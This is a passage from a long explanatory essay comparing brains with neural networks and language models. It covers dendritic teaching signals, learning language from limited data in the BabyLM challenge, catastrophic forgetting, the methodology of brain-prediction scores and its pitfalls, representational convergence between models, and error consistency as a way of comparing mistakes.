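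"Backpropagation and the brain", a 2020 review by Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, identified an idea common to such schemes. Feedback might nudge the activity of earlier neurons towards better values, and synapses might then change according to the difference between the nudged and the original activity. The brain would then never transmit an error as such. In the example above, h moves from 0.5 to 0.9, and w1 changes according to the difference of 0.4. The review also suggested that a pyramidal cell could keep the two kinds of signal apart, because it receives much of its incoming sensory signal near the cell body and much of its feedback at the far end of a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the cortex.

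### Teaching signals in living cortex

The main alternative is a broadcast signal. Dopamine and similar chemicals carry roughly the same message to large groups of neurons, that things went better or worse than expected. This signal can still change particular synapses if each one keeps a temporary record of its recent activity. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a simulation of this in a circuit for learning song, built on the reconstructed anatomy of a neuron. One input marks the moment in the song, and another signals the variation the bird has just tried. When the second follows the first by about 15 milliseconds, calcium floods into the synapse and leaves a tag. If dopamine then arrives, tagged synapses change. Mark Harnett of MIT says this kind of learning works but wastes information "because all the neurons and all the synapses basically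 get only one signal" (quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences).

Testing whether cortex also sends individual signals requires knowing which way each neuron should change, and nobody knows this for natural behaviour. Harnett's group therefore designed a task in which they chose how particular neurons affected the outcome. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the activity of two small groups of neurons, four or five in each, to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and more activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target. The two groups were intermingled in the same patch of cortex and began equally active, so the mouse couldn't succeed by raising or lowering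 the activity of the whole area. All six mice learned the task, mostly by reducing activity in the group that turned the pattern away. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

While the mice learned, the researchers recorded calcium signals, a stand-in for electrical activity, near each neuron's cell body and further out along its dendrite. They measured how much stronger or weaker the dendrite's signal was than expected from the cell body's activity. This difference moved in opposite directions in the two groups of neurons, whereas a broadcast error signal should have moved it the same way in both. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones, and this reversed when the pattern turned away. The relationship appeared in every mouse. When the researchers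 activated a type of inhibitory cell that suppresses the outer dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

This is the best evidence so far that cortex tailors teaching signals to individual neurons, which many neuroscientists had thought it wasn't precise enough to do. It still falls some way short of evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The inhibition also reduced the neurons' overall activity, and a mouse might fail to learn for that reason. Francioni and colleagues leave open how far the signals serve the current computation and how far they change synapses. They also don't know whether the signals come from higher areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from the local circuit.

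A limitation that matters more for the comparison with networks is that the neurons in the experiment controlled the screen directly, so they were in the position of w2. The hard part of backpropagation is w1, where a neuron affects the result only through other neurons. Neurons outside the two groups did show matching signals if their activity correlated with either group's. This is suggestive, but the correlation doesn't show that they contributed to the group's success.

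Elsewhere in the cortex the signals look different. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts, then moved both spouts to the right so that a well-practised lick hit the wrong one. After this mistake the mice corrected themselves about half the time and otherwise gave up. A sparse set of dendrites in the frontal cortex became strongly active only when the mouse corrected itself, whereas a pure error signal would have appeared in both cases, because the mistake was the same. Different parts of one neuron may also learn by different rules. PsyPost describes a study in which synapses on the outer dendrites changed according to whether their neighbours were active, while changes in synapses nearer the cell body depended on the neuron's own firing.

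Theorists are building on such findings. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), a preprint, proposes that feedback to the dendrites triggers bursts of spikes that drive synaptic change. Its simulated circuits, arranged in a hierarchy of areas, learn to recognize images. This handles the w1 case in simulation, but nobody has yet traced a teaching signal back through several stages of a living brain.

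### A hundred million words

The learning rule affects how much a system learns from its data, and people learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. A child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. By early adolescence the total is at most around 100 million. Developers train LLMs on trillions of words, and a model that has processed ten trillion has had about 100,000 times as many as the adolescent.

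Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested how well models can learn language from a human-scale 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Much of the scoring uses minimal pairs, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP, the standard English set, has 67,000 pairs covering 12 kinds of grammatical construction. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their majority answer is right 96% of the time.

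Those figures come from the 2024 competition, and scores have not risen steadily since. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a leaderboard snapshot from May 2026 in which the best English score was 80.75%, from about 100 million words. Since 2025 the organisers have tightened the rules by capping the total number of words a model can train on, including repeats, at a billion. That still allows ten passes through a text that a child hears once. The 2026 standings are provisional because this year's workshop is not until late October.

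The new multilingual version of the contest covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser's *Qwenfant* (2026) led at the time of submission, 11 points above their baseline. Part of the gain came from training on text that an LLM had summarised and translated. This is good engineering, but it makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about learning from little data, because the LLM was trained on far more words than any child hears. The competition's word count does not include that training text.

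Average BLiMP scores also hide some failures that linguists care about. To turn "The dog that can bark is asleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and gets "Is the dog that can bark asleep?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Can the dog that bark is asleep?" The correct rule depends on the sentence's structure, but the simple questions children mostly hear fit both rules. Noam Chomsky used cases like this to argue that children must start with innate constraints on grammar. Models trained only on transcripts of talk with children tended towards the rule based on word order, and GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words did little better than chance on question formation. Some researchers have said that LLMs refute Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues reply, I think correctly, that success after trillions of words can't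 refute a claim about what can be learned from a few million. Failure by today's small models doesn't prove the claim either.

Training the models on text more like what children hear hasn't reliably helped. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia, though another study found an advantage for a more speech-like mixture. Presenting easy sentences before hard ones was the most popular approach in 2025, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. If the models learned as children do, one would expect the kind of speech children hear to help them more.

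### Evolution, eyesight and inherited words

Evolution affects the comparison of words as it did the comparison of energy, because a network starts from random weights and a newborn's brain does not. This must explain part of the gap, but the genome can hold only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Even if all of it described the brain, there would be one bit for roughly every 16,000 synapses, which is too little to specify the strengths of the connections. The genome can specify types of cell, rough wiring and rules for learning, and a good set of those might greatly reduce the data a brain needs. Evolution therefore helps explain the gap without removing it, since a system born ready to learn a language from 50 million words still differs from one that isn't.

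The other common reply is that children take in much more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times the text used to train the largest LLMs then. But raw bytes are a poor measure. One second of looking at a wall is almost the same as the next, and children born blind learn to speak fluently without this data.

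BabyLM offers a small test of the idea, since entrants could train on captioned images as well as text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of those entries beat the organisers' baselines, and that none of the models that learned through exchanges with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. A captioned photograph gives a model much less than a child gets when a parent points at a dog, so these results don't tell us much about real childhood. But nobody has yet shown that adding sight or conversation lets a model learn from as few words as a child does.

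Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, agree that LLMs see orders of magnitude more language than any person but warn that it is hard to compare their efficiency like for like. They argue that language carries ideas that took many generations to work out. Few people would invent words for exact numbers, yet children learn them easily, and people without such words struggle to keep track of exact quantities. An LLM learns medicine, law and geography from the same text as grammar, and no child learns all of those by the age of five. Some of the 100,000-fold difference in words therefore goes toward knowledge that the child doesn't have. This makes the BabyLM results more useful than that ratio, because the models train on limited text and are tested mainly on grammar. On these tests, the models come close to people on average but fall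 well short on some of the constructions that children master.

### Learning without overwriting

A person who hears a new colleague's name in the morning can use it in the afternoon and may remember it for years. Biological learning happens on timescales from seconds to a lifetime, whereas Fellous and colleagues count only two for LLMs, a long and expensive training phase and then use, during which the weights do not change. An LLM that is told the name can use it for as long as the name remains in the text it is processing. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, but this does not change the network's weights.

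Developers could let the weights keep changing, but new training tends to damage old knowledge. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 by teaching a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. It rapidly lost the ability to add one as it learned to add two. They called the effect catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting.

A single unit with two inputs can show this kind of forgetting. Suppose its weights are 1 and 1, so that the input (1, 1) gives the correct answer, 2, and it must then learn that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only the first weight affects this new answer, so training raises that weight to 3, and the input (1, 1) now gives 4. The unit has enough capacity for both answers, since weights of 3 and −1 would get both right. Training finds those weights if the two examples alternate, but nothing in the procedure preserves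 the old answer if the unit trains on the new example alone.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. The rest of the cortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, which mixes them with older material, much like the alternating examples above. The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison. After surgeons removed most of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events but kept many from long before. The theory also fits recordings from rats, in which hippocampal cells that fired together during a run fired together again in later sleep. The division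 of labour is less strict than the original theory suggested. In later experiments, rats consolidated new facts within a day or so when these fitted something they already knew.

The text an LLM is processing corresponds roughly to the fast system, and its weights to the slow one, but no routine process moves what it learns from the text into the weights. Engineers can imitate replay by mixing old training data with new. They can also penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. These methods all reduce forgetting, and developers do update their models, so an LLM can learn after its initial training. Developers usually make these updates in occasional large batches, under supervision, whereas a brain updates its slow system every night.

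Even the fast system, learning from text in the prompt, takes a lot of training data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing their small models through prompts alone, without further training for each task, but concluded that the models had seen too little data to do this kind of learning reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can pick up a new game from a few examples long before hearing that many words.

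### Pooling what copies learn

Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, has come to think the most important difference is that copies of a digital network can share what they learn. Two copies have the same weights in the same places, so whatever one learns can be added directly to the other. Suppose a second copy of the two-weight chain is given a different example, with input 2 and target 1. Its hidden value is 1, its output is 2 and its error is 1, so its gradients are 4 for w1 and 1 for w2. The first copy's gradients were −2 and −0.5. The computer averages the two sets to get 1 for w1 and 0.25 for w2, and both copies make the same adjustment, so each also learns from the example given to the other.

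Developers train large models this way on thousands of chips at once, which is how one model can learn from trillions of words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words.

Brains can't do this, because no two are wired alike. A list of one person's synaptic strengths would be useless in another person's brain, which has no corresponding synapse for each number. Hinton calls this kind of system mortal, since its knowledge dies with the hardware. People share knowledge by talking instead, and a teacher's words lead the student to form their own connections. At fewer than 18 bits per token, as worked out earlier, a twenty-token sentence carries fewer than 360 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion numbers each time they combine what they have learned. Writing and schooling have let people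 pool knowledge through language for thousands of years, and LLMs are first trained on the result.

Hinton also connects copying with the gap in data. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses and lives for two or three billion seconds, so it has tens of thousands of connections for every second of experience. An LLM has far fewer weights and learns from far more data. He thinks evolution had to find a way to learn a lot from little experience using many connections, while backpropagation is good at fitting a lot of experience into relatively few. Synapses and weights aren't equivalent units, but the imbalance is so large that it would remain even after a generous correction for the difference.

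Averaging works when the copies start from the same weights and stay synchronized. Two models trained separately from different random weights may do the same job with their units in a different order, so averaging their weights usually produces a network that doesn't work. The copies of an LLM that answer users don't learn from one another either, because their weights are fixed during use. Their conversations can improve the model only if the developer collects them and trains on them later.

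## Compare the internal activity: can a network predict brain recordings?

Two systems can learn by different rules, from very different amounts of data, and still represent the same things. To test whether a network and a brain do, researchers present the same pictures or sentences to both, record the activity in each, and calculate a brain score, which measures how well the network's activations predict the brain's responses. High brain scores are the main evidence for claiming that today's networks resemble brains internally.

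### From sentences to a score

Many language studies use brain recordings that Francisco Pereira and colleagues published in 2018. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, describe the set-up. Participants read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time, with four seconds for each sentence. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. Blood flow rises a few seconds after neurons become active. The recordings have one image per sentence, and each image has one number per voxel, a block of tissue a few millimetres across. The larger of the two experiments had 384 sentences.

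The same sentences then go through a language model. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, produces 1,600 activations for each token at each of its 48 layers. Adding up each activation across the tokens of a sentence gives 1,600 numbers per sentence for each layer.

A linear regression connects the two sets of numbers. For each voxel, it looks for 1,600 coefficients such that the activations, each multiplied by its coefficient and added together, come close to the voxel's response. This is too much freedom for 384 sentences, since an ordinary regression could fit the responses perfectly even if the activations were random. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

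(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on data set aside for this. They then predict the voxel's responses to sentences not used in the fitting and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because two recordings of the same person reading the same sentence differ. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve on those recordings. They usually base it on how well repeated recordings, or recordings of different people, agree. Many studies divide the model's score by this ceiling.

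Suppose a model's predictions correlate 0.24 with a voxel's responses, and the ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect model would reach, is 0.40. The model then reaches 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 60%, of the ceiling. The share of variance a model explains is the square of its correlation, so this model explains 0.24², or about 6%, of the variance in the recording. A perfect model would explain 0.40², or 16%, so this one explains 36% of the variance that any model could. The 60%, 36% and 6% figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The ceiling is also an estimate, and if the researchers had put it at 0.30, the same model would have reached 80% of it.

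Real scores for language can be lower than in this example. When Feghhi and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on Pereira's recordings, it explained between 3% and 4% of the raw variance in the brain's language areas.

### The results that made the method famous

The method first attracted wide attention in vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues optimised a network to recognise objects and compared it with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Its last layer predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the brain's processing of objects, and its middle layers predicted responses in an earlier area, V4. They had not fitted the network's weights to the recordings. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better.

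Other studies have found the same order of layers. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that early layers of a network fit V4 better and later layers fit IT better. The best layer for IT had a correlation of 0.88 after correction for noise. In the primary visual cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel found their edge-detecting cells, *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* found that the fifth of a network's sixteen layers predicted responses best, explaining 51.6% of the explainable variance, against 31% for the first layer.

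*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) reached a similar conclusion without regression. It compared 37 models with human and monkey IT using representational similarity analysis. This method measures how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differ, does the same for the model, and compares the two tables of differences. Models that were better at sorting objects into categories had tables more like IT's.

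This method can easily make different systems look similar. If every animal in a set of pictures is furry and every vehicle is shiny, a system that sorts by texture and a system that sorts by shape will produce almost the same table. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates the problem in simulations, where two systems that classified objects in qualitatively different ways got high similarity scores. The paper recommends altering the pictures so that such features no longer go together.

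The best-known result for language comes from Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who in 2021 tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the recordings, which Schrimpf's group took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers with random weights also did surprisingly well, and the group suggested that the transformer's design might itself make its computations more like the brain's.

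Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people with epilepsy listened to a podcast. These electrodes can track activity from one millisecond to the next, which fMRI can't do. Activity just before a word began already carried information about that word, and the group concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts what comes next. But the preceding words also carry information about the next one, so the activity may reflect those words rather than a prediction. GPT-2's activations, which depend on context, predicted activity at more electrodes than static word vectors did, which are lists of numbers that stay the same wherever a word appears. However, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* that static vectors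 still predicted activity at many electrodes.

Even a perfect score would not show that the two systems follow the same procedure. The two supermarket tills from earlier, one decimal and one binary, show why. Suppose an engineer measures a voltage in the decimal till that is proportional to the total, and tries to predict it from the six binary digits in the other till. A linear regression with coefficients in the proportion 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 will predict the voltage exactly, because weighting the digits this way gives the total. For example, 111110 is 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 62. The prediction shows that both tills represent the total, but not that one reached it by carrying tens and the other by carrying twos.

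### Slow signals and split passages

Schrimpf's group had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. This is a problem with fMRI because the blood signal changes slowly, so images taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Suppose a voxel happens to run 0.3 above its average for the whole of one passage, and three of the passage's four sentences are in the training set. The regression can then predict 0.3 for the fourth sentence, whatever that sentence means, as long as the passage can be identified from the model's activations.

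Feghhi and colleagues built a model that could do nothing but exploit this. It assigns similar numbers to sentences from the same passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages, and it contains no information about words. With random splits, this model predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of Pereira's experiments and 63% in the other. If researchers hold out whole passages instead, the model scores zero, because its numbers for those passages are unrelated to its numbers for the rest. GPT2-XL's score falls but stays above zero.

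Holding out whole passages also reversed the results for individual layers. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, but its middle layers scored highest with whole passages held out, so a researcher relying on random splits would have picked the wrong layers as the most brain-like. In one experiment, the two patterns of scores across layers had a correlation of −0.93.

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the comparison between models, using 36 of Schrimpf's 43 and eight newer ones. GPT-style models, which see only the preceding words, no longer had a consistent advantage over recurrent networks or over transformers that also see later words. This removes one reason to think that next-word prediction makes a network especially brain-like. As in the original comparison, static word vectors scored lower than models that use context, and this held on all three datasets.

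Sentence length and position in the passage largely explain why untrained transformers succeeded at predicting brain recordings. On Pereira's recordings, these two features accounted for 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and all of it in the other. An untrained network encodes length by accident, because one of its nonlinear functions makes activations slightly positive on average, so their sum grows with every extra token. It encodes position through the position codes attached to its tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues had already used the untrained scores to propose thinking of language processing in the brain as an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder.

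The trained GPT2-XL predicts a small part of brain activity. Feghhi and colleagues added simple features one at a time to see how much of that part they accounted for. Sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors together accounted for 81% of it in the first experiment and 90% in the second. Adding word senses, which distinguish a computer mouse from the animal, and information about sentence structure raised these shares to 90% and 98%. On a dataset of electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence alone accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL predicted.

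These datasets are also small, and Feghhi and colleagues did not test newer ones with many hours of recording per person, where context might matter more. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many studies already hold out continuous stretches of data. Their criticism applies to one influential study and the work that followed its methods, so it doesn't show that every high brain score is an artefact.

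### Scores that survive without the brain

A more drastic check is to break the link between the recordings and the sentences, then see how much of the score remains. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026), an October preprint, applies this check to language models given extra training to make them more like the brain. The training used the 627 sentences from both of Pereira's experiments and rewarded the model for arranging them in its activations the way the fMRI responses did. Rahbar measured agreement with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if two systems arrange the same sentences identically.

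For the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, this raised the score from 0.10 to 0.34. The ceiling, which Rahbar estimated from two separate groups of participants, was about 0.54. Rahbar then repeated the training with the fMRI responses shuffled, so that each sentence was paired with another sentence's response. The trained model still scored 0.31 against the real responses. Training towards random noise also gave 0.31. Across three model sizes, training on shuffled or random targets produced between 83% and 92% of the score reached with the real ones.

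Part of the explanation is that CKA can be well above zero even for unrelated data. Rahbar had compressed the fMRI responses to 128 dimensions, and a shuffled copy of them scored 0.204 against the original. That is almost exactly the number of dimensions divided by the number of sentences (128 ÷ 627). The pattern held for the other numbers of dimensions Rahbar tried, so anyone can calculate this baseline before training a model. With 256 dimensions, two unrelated targets would score about 0.41.

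The real responses scored between 0.03 and 0.07 higher than the broken ones, a statistically reliable difference at every size. However, Rahbar measured these scores on the same sentences used in training, so they are not comparable with held-out regression scores like those of Feghhi and colleagues. The result is most relevant to attempts to make models more brain-like by training them on a similarity score.

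Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. His test, L-PACT, counts a model as aligned with the brain only if it passes all four of its requirements:

- The model's activations must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than the best of several deliberately broken versions of the same activations.
- The model must reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain areas.
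- Removing a particular kind of information from the activations must damage the predictions in the places one would expect.
- The agreement between model and brain must come close to the agreement between brains.

One of the broken versions shifts the activations in time, so that they stay just as smooth but line up with the wrong words. The requirement about brain areas resembles a proposal for vision in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, which argues that a model of the brain should reproduce how brain regions relate to one another, partly because models rank differently under different measures of similarity.

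No model met any of the four requirements. Of 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy, 196 beat the simple features, but none of those also beat the broken versions. Jia also checked whether the test could give a positive result. In one set of recordings, activity from one run reproduced the pattern from another run well enough to meet the requirement about brain areas.

The negative result is still weaker than it sounds. In the podcast recordings, one person's brain failed to meet that requirement when compared with another person's, so a language model's failure there means little. Over 90% of the 414 comparisons come from a single dataset, and the model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 comparisons, far below what other studies find. The processed recordings and activations that Jia reanalysed may have carried too little signal for any model to do well.

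### Shared word meanings or shared computation?

If a network predicts some brain activity for reasons related to language, the network and the brain might perform similar computations or only represent similar facts about words. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities using recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and tested each model on a complete run of about ten minutes that they had not used to fit the regression.

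The main model was a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. It predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, though the correlations were tiny. The highest correlation, averaged over large networks of brain regions, was 0.038.

Yang and colleagues found that most pairs of the transformer's layers predicted most brain regions about equally well, even though the activations changed a good deal from layer to layer. They did not find the progression expected if the layers matched successive stages of processing in the brain, with early layers best at predicting regions that deal with sound and late layers best at predicting regions that combine information into a story. The information that predicts brain activity seems to be present near the start and to remain through the later layers, which would fit a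 word's basic meaning.

FastText's static word vectors predicted brain recordings at least as well as BERT's last layer in all three languages. The two models differ in more than their use of context, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with BERT's own input, which context has not yet affected. The last layer did better, and in 46 of the 416 regions it explained variance that the input did not. Those regions weren't concentrated in the areas expected to handle context.

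The study's design limited how much context could help. The model received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while the listeners had heard the whole story so far. The story is also grammatically simple, and fMRI is too slow to catch rapid processing within a sentence. Hadidi and colleagues found that models with context had an advantage on all three of their datasets. The studies disagree about how much context adds, but in all of them static word meanings can account for a large part of what the models predict. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* had earlier reached the conclusion in its title, but with randomly split data.

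The shared information can be even simpler than meaning. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes language models that were trained only on text but predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. The models represented word length, and longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken. When her group removed word length from a model's activations, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Her group could recognise the coincidence because scientists already know a good deal about what the auditory cortex does, but they have no such check for many other brain areas.

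*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlation between models and fMRI recordings persisted with fewer dimensions and with other measures of similarity, and that it was specific to models trained on human language. This is evidence that some of the correspondence depends on language, and it makes the correspondence harder to dismiss as something any large set of numbers would produce. It doesn't show whether the models and the brain share meanings or computation, because a model trained on something other than language would lack both.

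### Training a model away from the brain

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing how well an already trained network predicts brain recordings. Rahbar instead trained models to predict the recordings better. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained three small language models (BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters) to be worse at predicting them.

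The researchers gave each model an extra output and trained that output to predict fMRI responses. As it learned, the training procedure adjusted the rest of the model to make its activations less useful for the prediction. At the same time, ordinary training on text kept the model good at predicting words. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme. Control models went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in shuffled order, which caused the same kind of disruption without targeting real information about the brain.

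Merlin and Toneva then tested both versions on more than 200 datasets. In each, a small classifier predicts a linguistic property from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or which person a pronoun refers to. The models trained away from the brain did worse overall than the controls, even though both predicted words about equally well. The effect was statistically significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings and was inconsistent with the other set, where the training had removed less of the alignment. The differences within particular areas, such as syntax and semantics, were all in the same direction but were not significant on average. In the reverse experiment, models trained towards the brain beat the controls in every setting, though they didn't always beat the original models.

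Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that the information that predicts brain recordings overlaps with information that is useful for language, which would be unlikely if brain scores came entirely from artefacts such as slow drift in the blood signal. But the training removes anything that helps to predict the recordings, including information about word meaning, and a model that has lost some of that information will do worse on language tests whether or not it processes language as a brain does. A useful control would be to remove a similar amount of information about word meaning without using brain recordings, and see whether performance falls by the same amount.

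Rahbar also tested whether alignment helps, and found no benefit. On BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM contest, the smallest model scored 74.5% after training to increase its alignment with the brain and 74.1% after training on the text alone, a difference well within chance. Merlin and Toneva used different recordings, a different way of increasing alignment and a different measure. Their classifiers test what information is present in a model's activations, some of which the model may not use, while BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair.

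Toneva argues that neuroscientists should treat networks as they treat mice or fruit flies, as complicated systems that nobody built to test a theory of the brain but that researchers can experiment on. For example, researchers can remove information about word length from a network to see what happens, which they couldn't do with a person's brain. If a model isn't similar enough to the brain to be useful, researchers can train it on brain recordings of people listening to stories, which she calls brain-tuning. She says that tuned models predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that these predictions rely on more than word length.

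This programme doesn't require networks to work like brains in general, just as research on flies doesn't require flies to be like people in general. But a high brain score for a brain-tuned model is not evidence that networks come to resemble brains on their own, because researchers trained that model to resemble brains.

### Do networks converge on one picture of the world?

If networks and brains correspond because both pick up structure in language and in the world, networks should also resemble one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same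 objects, and a system that learns enough from either should end up representing the objects.

To test this, Huh's group gave photographs to image models and their captions to language models, then checked whether the photographs and captions had matching nearest neighbours. For example, if a beach photograph is closest to a harbour photograph in the image model, the beach caption should be closest to the harbour caption in the language model. More capable language models matched the image models more closely. But the score reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the group left open whether this was a weak match or a strong one obscured by noise.

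*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gröger, Wen and Brbić later recalibrated the evidence for convergence. Model size affects common similarity measures, so larger models can appear to converge when their content has not become more alike. Rahbar's baseline, which rose with the number of dimensions, is a related problem. After correcting for size, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement, but agreement about close neighbours persisted. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

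Six words placed along a line illustrate the difference between the two hypotheses. One model puts dog at 0, wolf at 1, car at 5, lorry at 6, apple at 20 and pear at 21. Another puts dog at 0, wolf at 1, apple at 5, pear at 6, car at 20 and lorry at 21. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the larger arrangement differs. Dog is closer to car than to apple in the first model, and closer to apple than to car in the second.

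Similar training data and design, rather than the structure of reality, might also explain the agreement between networks. Most large models learn from overlapping internet data, and many use the same basic design. They could therefore converge on the biases in that data. A cleaner test would compare models trained on data with as little in common as possible.

Pierucci and colleagues describe the universal representation hypothesis, which is that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match human brain responses than features peculiar to one network. This would help researchers guess which parts of a network are worth comparing with a brain. But as Pierucci and colleagues also point out, two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept, so agreement among networks can't replace a comparison with people.

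## Compare the behaviour: do they make the same mistakes?

A network can represent the same things as a brain and still use them differently, so we also need to compare what people and networks do. Their mistakes reveal more about their methods than their accuracy does. Two pupils who both score 80% in an exam may have lost marks on entirely different questions. The decimal and binary supermarket tills described earlier printed identical receipts until each failed to carry a digit, and only their wrong totals showed that they added in different ways.

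If a person and a network each name 99 out of 100 photographs correctly, there are almost no mistakes to compare. Researchers therefore use harder images, such as silhouettes, line drawings and photographs covered in noise, and check whether people and networks fail on the same ones.

### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two systems agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this agreement with what chance would produce:

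κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 0 when the systems share no more mistakes than expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose two systems each classify 80 out of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If the observed agreement is 72%, κ is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. Each system made 20 mistakes, and they share six, compared with the four expected by chance. Nearly all of the 72% agreement comes from both systems being fairly good at the task.

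*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ has a simple interpretation when the two systems are equally accurate. If one system copied the other's response on one image in eight and answered independently on the rest, κ would be 0.125.

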